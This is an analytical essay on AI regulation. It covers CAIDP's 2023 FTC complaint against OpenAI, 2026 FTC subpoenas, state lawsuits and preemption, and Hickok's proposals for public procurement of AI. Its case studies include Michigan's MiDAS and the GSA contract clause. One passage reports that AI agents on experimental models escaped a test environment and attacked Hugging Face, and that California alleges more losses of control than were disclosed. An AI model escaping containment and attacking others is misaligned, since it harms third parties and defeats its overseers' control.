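O'Melveny doubted that the FTC had the authority to grant everything on this list. The agency could seek an injunction, but would probably need to investigate first. It could write rules only for practices it had reason to believe were "prevalent", and only after a lengthy public process. The firm therefore predicted, correctly, that the complaint was unlikely to stop GPT in the near future.

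Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised a broader objection in a letter to FTC chair Lina Khan (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). He accepted that the FTC could pursue unfair or deceptive practices, but argued that it had traditionally dealt with harm from a product's use. Policing the design of AI models, he argued, would be like regulating how phones are built to enforce the do-not-call registry. He also argued that an agency looking for bias or misinformation in training data would end up policing constitutionally protected speech.

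The FTC had intervened in AI development before. In 2021 it required the developer of a photo app to delete models and algorithms as well as users' photos, and in a 2022 settlement it made another company destroy algorithms built on children's data. Both cases concerned the misuse of personal data and ended in settlements, so they don't show that a court would let the FTC judge the opinions in a model's answers or their accuracy. Cruz's objection is therefore strong against the allegations about bias and false answers, but much weaker against those about leaked chats or unsupported performance claims.

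CAIDP's use of FTC guidance is also open to challenge. Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) describes such guidance as non-binding, and words like "explainable" don't tell a company what it must do. CAIDP also argued that the OECD AI Principles, and a set of guidelines endorsed by experts and civil society groups, were "established public policies" that the FTC was "expected" to consider. The statute, which CAIDP quoted in a footnote, provides only that the agency "may" consider such policies, and it bars the agency from making them the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

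Guidance can still give companies fair warning of how the FTC interprets Section 5. But the law seems to have required less than CAIDP wanted. The complaint cites FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter's support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill to require companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias and other problems. The bill would have been less necessary if Section 5 had already clearly imposed that duty.

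A halt would also have had drawbacks. O'Melveny warned that it could reduce competition and help China, and Google and Baidu had released rival chatbots that month. A ban on OpenAI alone might have moved users to those products without improving safety. CAIDP's request for rules covering the whole market partly addresses this problem, but those rules would have come much later than the halt. CAIDP also quoted the unfairness test twice but never weighed GPT-4's benefits against its risks, which the test requires.

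### What the FTC did

At an FTC meeting on 18 May 2023, CAIDP's Christabel Randolph told the commissioners that the organisation had not even received an acknowledgement. On 10 July CAIDP filed a supplement describing investigations of OpenAI in Italy, Canada, Japan and other countries. Three days later the *Washington Post* published a leaked FTC demand for information from OpenAI. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) reported that the agency had sent the 20-page document that week.

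CAIDP announced the investigation under the headline "Following CAIDP Complaint, FTC Launches Investigation" and wrote that the FTC's demand "closely traces" CAIDP's concerns. The investigation did follow the complaint, and the demand does overlap with it. According to Mintz, the FTC's 49 questions covered training data, safety checks before release and the March privacy leak, all of which CAIDP had raised. Cruz wrote in a letter that the FTC also asked about risks listed in the GPT-4 System Card, CAIDP's main source.

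This makes it plausible that the March complaint influenced the FTC, but doesn't prove it, because the System Card and the leak were public knowledge. The July supplement is an unlikely cause, because the FTC would have had at most a few days to write a document of that length in response.

The investigation may have had other prompts too. Khan had called for AI regulation in the *New York Times* in early May, and FTC staff had discussed possible scrutiny of training data with Senate staff on 2 June. One of the FTC's two main subjects was harm to people's reputations, which was not among CAIDP's main allegations. A more obvious source for it is a defamation suit mentioned in the Regulatory Review, filed in June after ChatGPT allegedly accused a Georgia radio host of embezzlement. LexBlog notes that several class actions over privacy and intellectual property had also preceded the investigation.

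CAIDP filed a 37-page second supplement in November and urged the FTC to move faster. The investigation has no publicly known outcome, and OpenAI continued to release new models. The leak of the demand may still have had some effect, since The Regulatory Review described the demand as a checklist of the practices the FTC expected from AI companies.

EPIC (2024), a privacy group that Rotenberg used to lead, filed its own FTC complaint against OpenAI in October 2024. Bloomberg's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported that the FTC had ordered seven chatbot companies, including OpenAI, to provide information about children's safety. The orders were part of a study, not an enforcement case.

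### From a pause to precise rules

Hickok's emphasis is different in the interview *AI governance is a function of trust*, which is undated but probably from 2025 or early 2026. It gives her title as president and policy director, which she acquired between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, and it was online by May 2026.

Hickok complains that since 2023 the field has become "too focused on large language models" and neglects the older systems that still affect credit, hiring, healthcare and housing. She says existing laws cover much of the harm and legislators should fill specific gaps. She praises Japan and Vietnam for using regulation to guide companies as well as penalise them, and attributes stalled AI investment in the UK partly to unclear rules.

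Much of this is consistent with the 2023 campaign. The complaint relied on an existing law. CAIDP's concerns about GPT-4 included two of the gaps she names in the interview, transparency and human oversight. Her concern about hiring systems predates the campaign.

Hickok's proposed remedy has changed more. A halt to a company's main product, followed by rules for an entire industry, is hard to describe as "surgical". CAIDP's campaign also added to the attention on language models that she now considers excessive. She doesn't withdraw the call for a pause, but the interviewer doesn't ask about it. She was also answering questions about companies and investors, whereas the 2023 letter was a joint appeal for urgent action. Most likely, her view of existing law has stayed much the same, while her public emphasis has moved from stopping releases to making obligations clear.

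### Consumer law after the 2026 incidents

Regulators have since relied much more on the kind of law CAIDP invoked. There is no evidence that its complaint prompted them, and they had newer reasons to act.

The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, which CBS News confirmed with the agency (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). By then a Republican administration had appointed the FTC's chair, so both parties' appointees have treated AI developers as subject to Section 5. A subpoena only gathers evidence and doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

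The states have gone further, starting with Florida, which sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Fortune (2026) reported a multistate investigation the same month, and eight more states sued on 14 October. The main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, while its products encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted with violence or suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

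The states' suits fit consumer law better than CAIDP's 2023 complaint did. CAIDP relied mainly on risks that OpenAI had admitted, while the states allege false reassurances and injuries caused by the product.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, tests the law in a less familiar area. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that its tests were secure while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the further allegation that the company admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly.

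California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, possibly because Hugging Face was the victim of an attack rather than a consumer misled by an advertisement. A public nuisance claim concerns interference with rights shared by a community, so the people at risk need not be OpenAI's customers. OpenAI told Boone that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

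The incident makes the fear of losing control expressed in the 2023 letter look more reasonable than it did at the time. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was that dangerous, because the attack came three years later and involved much more capable models. The remedy CAIDP chose, a ban on commercial releases, would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped during testing.

California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, and $5 billion if it instead counted each of a million misled Californians. Hickok said in the interview that large firms can treat fines as a cost of doing business, which would clearly be true here at the lower total. The court orders California is seeking, which would make OpenAI change its practices, could therefore matter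 more than the penalties.

The suits show that enforcers think consumer law applies to AI developers, but it is too early to know whether courts agree. States can also win changes without a ruling. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. In each case, though, the authorities acted after the alleged harm, while CAIDP had wanted an assessment before release.

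### State laws and federal preemption

The states' role also depends on preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. CAIDP opposed preemption.

Supporters of preemption argue that because companies sell the same models nationwide, 50 sets of rules raise costs and the strictest state can end up setting policy for the others. Hickok's comments give this argument some support. She says in the interview that small and medium-sized companies cannot absorb fines as large ones can, and that regulatory uncertainty discourages investment. The recent suits could add to that uncertainty, because courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI and may rule differently.

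A single national standard would require a federal law, and Congress has passed no general law on AI. Preempting state laws without one would leave companies with fewer rules without making the rules clearer. A ban limited to AI-specific state laws might leave suits like those of 2026 largely unaffected, because they rely mainly on general consumer law. But it would remove state requirements for disclosure, human oversight or assessment before release, which are the kinds of requirements Hickok wants new legislation to add.

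## Public procurement as a check on government AI

Governments can also impose requirements as customers, without waiting for a legislature. Public procurement is how government bodies specify, buy and manage goods and services. Hickok argues that governments have endorsed trustworthy AI but, as she told Hindi (2024) in *UMSI lecturer Merve Hickok publishes new book on dangers of AI*, "we still procure these systems like we do traditional software". She wants agencies to turn principles into requirements when they buy, because they have the most leverage over a vendor while still specifying the work.

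Hickok develops the argument in three texts. *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* (2022) is a journal paper that lists her affiliation as AIethicist.org. *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights* (2024), written with Evanna Hu, makes proposals for US federal policy. Her book, *From Trustworthy AI Principles to Public Procurement Practices* (2024), draws on interviews with more than 20 procurement professionals in several countries. CAIDP issued none of the three, so they are among the clearest statements of Hickok's own views.

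Hickok and Hu start with procurement because American agencies rarely build their own AI. Civilian federal agencies alone had more than 1,200 current or planned uses for it. Federal buying rules can also influence purchasing outside federal agencies, since states consult them, some federal grants require compliance with them, and many vendors sell to both federal and state governments. The people affected have little choice, since they can't change police forces the way they can change banks. This strengthens Hickok's complaint to Congress that US contracts don't require algorithmic accountability.

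### Why AI is harder to buy than ordinary software

An agency that buys payroll software can list the calculations it needs and check them. A machine learning system's behaviour depends partly on data, so a product that worked on one population may fail on another. Its performance may also change after delivery, as the vendor retrains it or the people it assesses change. A health official in Catalonia, interviewed for *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches*, concluded that "we must procure uncertainty, not just the product".

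Even an agency that notices a bad result may be unable to find the cause. Some models are too complex for their own developers to explain, and vendors can withhold details as trade secrets. Hickok points out that US freedom of information law exempts trade secrets, so journalists and the people affected may learn even less than the agency.

Dependence on the vendor then makes a mistake hard to undo. Europol, the EU's police agency, considered suing over problems with software from the data company Palantir but could not fully end its dependence on the company. Britain's health service hired Palantir for £1 in March 2020 under a fast-track procedure and later extended the contract for £23.5 million. Palantir gave New Orleans a predictive policing system for free, so the agreement never went through procurement or a council vote. Hickok uses these cases to show how vendors become established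 in public agencies. The New Orleans case also exposes a gap in her remedy. Safeguards that apply only to purchases don't cover donated systems, so the rules would have to cover any system an agency uses, however the agency got it.

Most of these problems exist to some degree with ordinary software, which also has updates, secret code and switching costs. An Open Contracting Partnership article compares buying AI to buying something hazardous, but says a spam filter is much less dangerous than facial recognition for the police. That suggests basing safeguards on the harm a wrong decision could do. Hickok partly agrees, since she wants the same obligations for systems that agencies build themselves.

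### From the first decision to the exit

Hickok and Hu would first require an agency to show that it needs AI. The agency should have evidence that the system outperforms other methods and works in the setting where staff will use it. They would ban systems with no valid scientific basis, among which they count emotion recognition and predictive policing. They would also require vendors to support their claims with peer-reviewed research.

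Peer review helps only if the research tested the relevant task. To show bias in facial recognition, Hickok and Hu's own article cites a 2018 study that found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women, but that study tested software that guesses a person's gender. The article opens with a different kind of error, a false match. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid, who then spent a week in jail, because software had confused him with a thief in Louisiana. Hickok's 2022 paper includes more relevant evidence, a US government test in which false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

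The next step is an impact assessment, which combines the vendor's analysis, the agency's knowledge and comments from outsiders. Hickok and Hu recommend a Dutch government template that covers the system's objective, data, outputs and effects on fundamental rights. If the assessment predicts a harm that nobody can mitigate, the agency should not buy the system. They also want human rights to rank as highly as other major criteria when officials compare bids, but this could undercut the rule against buying harmful systems. If an agency scores performance, price and rights out of ten, with equal weight, a bid with 9, 9 and 2 beats one with 6, 6 and 7 by 20 points to 19. To keep the rule, the agency would also need a minimum score for rights.

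Hickok and Hu argue that, before awarding a contract, the agency should publish the main characteristics of the training data, the reasons for choosing the model, and the test methods and results. Vendors could keep their source code private. The contract should allow independent testing and ensure that people get enough information to challenge a decision. Hickok and Hu insist on disclosure before the award because an agency that discovers a problem after signing may find it hard to cancel.

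Monitoring should continue for as long as the agency uses the system, perhaps with a reassessment at each contract renewal. Hickok adds that qualified staff should be in place before an agency decides to buy. The paper and the article describe the danger of dependence on a supplier in more detail than the exit terms that would prevent it. At a minimum, an agency needs its data in a format that another supplier can use and some way of doing the work while it switches.

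Hickok and Hu reject the complaint that these requirements would drive companies away, arguing that successful businesses would hardly abandon such a large market. This is convincing for large vendors, but compliance could be a heavier burden for small ones. If it cost $200,000, it would take up 2% of a $10 million contract but 40% of a $500,000 one. Lighter requirements for low-risk systems would reduce the problem.

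### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits and reduce spending. Private vendors built it at the state's request. Hickok writes that the system wrongly accused more than 40,000 people, some of whom lost their homes or went bankrupt, and that 93% of the accusations were false.

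The two figures come from different counts. The state's first review, in 2016, covered 22,427 cases and concluded that about 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. A larger review in 2017 found errors in 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone, and in 44% of another 22,589 with some staff involvement. That is about 44,000 wrong findings, which supports Hickok's total but not her percentage. The 44% error rate also suggests that human involvement is a weak safeguard by itself, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

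One cause was that MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven without work. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits.

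Hickok's first step might not have stopped the purchase, because catching fraud is a legitimate aim and a computer can compare records faster than staff can. Evidence that MiDAS worked would have been much harder to produce. If the agency had run the system on old claims before letting it make real decisions, and asked staff to check 20 randomly chosen fraud findings, they would probably have found about 17 wrong. That test is the safeguard most likely to have caught the failure.

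The later steps would have helped too. An impact assessment should have covered what happens to people who never see the questionnaire. Publishing the averaging rule would have let benefits lawyers spot the flaw. Monitoring could have shortened a failure that lasted nearly two years, if the agency had counted how often its fraud findings were overturned on appeal. Leaving the system would have been harder, because the agency had cut about a third of its staff.

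MiDAS is weaker evidence that AI needs special treatment, because it mostly applied fixed rules and a competent test of ordinary software would have found the error. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal better supports that part of Hickok's argument, since the tax authority used a self-learning model to select families for fraud checks. The authorities wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of families, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. In her 2022 paper, Hickok mistakenly attributes the scandal to SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court stopped in 2020. Her 2024 article with Hu describes the tax authority's algorithm and does not repeat the mistake.

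### Can the buyer be the gatekeeper?

Michigan also shows the best argument against relying on procurement. The agency wanted a system that would find more fraud and save money, and the same agency would have judged whether the system was fair.

In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, criticizes Britain's approach to public-sector AI. The British government decided in 2023 to rely on existing regulators and five broad principles instead of new AI legislation. Sanchez-Graells calls the public-sector approach "regulation by contract" and a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible answer, given with great confidence, that is wrong.

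Regulation by contract assumes that the public buyer is stronger than the vendor, and that the buyer makes the rules and the vendor follows them. Sanchez-Graells replies that a procurement office would have to control both the vendor and the office's own colleagues who want to use the system. Officials who don't understand a system well also depend on standards that the industry helped to write, and on the vendor's account of whether it meets them. The resulting paperwork can give the impression that somebody has checked the system when nobody independent has. He would give the job to an independent authority.

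Sanchez-Graells and Hickok agree on much of the diagnosis. His *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* (2024) identifies financial pressure as one reason governments adopt AI systems. Hickok notes that the shortage of staff and skills that makes AI attractive to an agency also leaves it unable to question what it buys. Both want legal protection beyond the contract. Hickok and Hu present procurement rules as useful before and after wider regulation, and they would make the rules mandatory and the results public. Sanchez-Graells's criticism of vague British guidance therefore doesn't fully apply to their plan.

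His point about self-interest does apply, because Hickok and Hu leave the final decision with the agency that wants the system. Public comment and independent testing make a bad decision harder to hide, but they don't stop it unless someone outside the agency can block the purchase. There is some evidence for outside checks from the Netherlands, where Hickok reports that the Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed basic requirements. Nine is a small sample, though, and the audit couldn't show whether approval by an independent body would have prevented the faults.

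A better test would compare similar systems in agencies that assess their own purchases and in agencies that need outside approval. Researchers could count the purchases blocked or changed under each arrangement, and the wrongful decisions that followed. If self-assessment rarely blocked a purchase and errors stayed common, Sanchez-Graells would be right that the process gives false security. If mandatory buying rules reduced errors without outside approval, Hickok's safeguards would be worth having even where no new authority exists.

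Interviews like those in Hickok's book can't settle this. Procurement professionals can explain how officials buy AI, where the rules fail and which practices they find useful. They are less likely to know how many people a system harmed, and may be reluctant to criticise their own agencies. A group of this size, spread over several countries, also can't show how common a problem is. If a problem affects one buyer in ten, even a random sample of 20 buyers has a 12% chance of including nobody affected.

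### What governments now put in their contracts

The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, last updated in 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Using them is voluntary, but the AI Act backs the full version with binding duties on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. *The contractual vacuum* points out that the Act also gives public bodies duties as users, so they cannot simply rely on the supplier's compliance. This answers part of Sanchez-Graells's objection, because a weak negotiator cannot bargain those duties away. But the duties don't give public buyers expertise, which *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* identifies as a continuing gap.

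Hickok and Hu had urged the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for federal agencies, to finish its guidance and require assessments during procurement. OMB's March 2024 memorandum required impact assessments, real-world testing and monitoring for AI that affects rights or safety, and a second memorandum that autumn covered procurement. The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025. It kept assessments, testing, monitoring, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI, and told agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor. It dropped the duty to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, which makes the right to appeal less useful. Neither administration adopted the ban on unscientific systems that Hickok and Hu wanted.

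The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, has gone further by writing contract terms for AI. It published a first draft clause in March 2026, a revision in June and a final version in late September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a policy that GSA can use before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend it at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially worsens bias, safety or performance.

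| Safeguard | EU model clauses (high-risk) | OMB memoranda of 2025 | GSA clause of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing that AI is needed | Left to the buyer | Purpose and expected benefit | None |
| Impact assessment | Supplier manages risks; the AI Act requires many public users to assess effects on rights | Required for high-impact uses | None of its own |
| Disclosure | Technical documents for the buyer | Public list of AI uses, with exceptions | Evidence of compliance for the agency |
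| Monitoring | Logs, audits and corrections | Required for high-impact uses | Government tests and seven-day notice |
| Exit | Mostly left to the main contract | Data portability and terms against lock-in | Suspension at any time; capped payment for removal costs |

When the government terminates a contract for cause, the cap limits what the contractor owes for removing the system to 25% of the affected order. If removing a system supplied under a $2 million order cost $800,000, the agency would have to pay at least $300,000.

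The clause's history partly supports both sides of the argument about gatekeeping. Companies objected to the drafts but stayed in the market, as Hickok and Hu had predicted. They also won concessions after industry criticised the March draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets and the cap on removal costs among the June changes. This resembles the supplier influence over the rules that Sanchez-Graells describes.

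The government's aims also differed from Hickok's. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have barred a system from refusing government requests because of the vendor's policies. It also defined unbiased AI largely as AI free of partisan judgments, naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". GSA removed most of that language from the final version. The government can still choose what its bias tests measure, but that power does not require it to test for the unequal error rates that concern Hickok.

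GSA also narrowed the clause. The March draft applied to AI systems in general, but Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the final version covers products in which a large language model is a material feature. A federal agency could therefore buy a benefits system like MiDAS, or the kind of facial recognition software that led to Reid being jailed, without using the clause.
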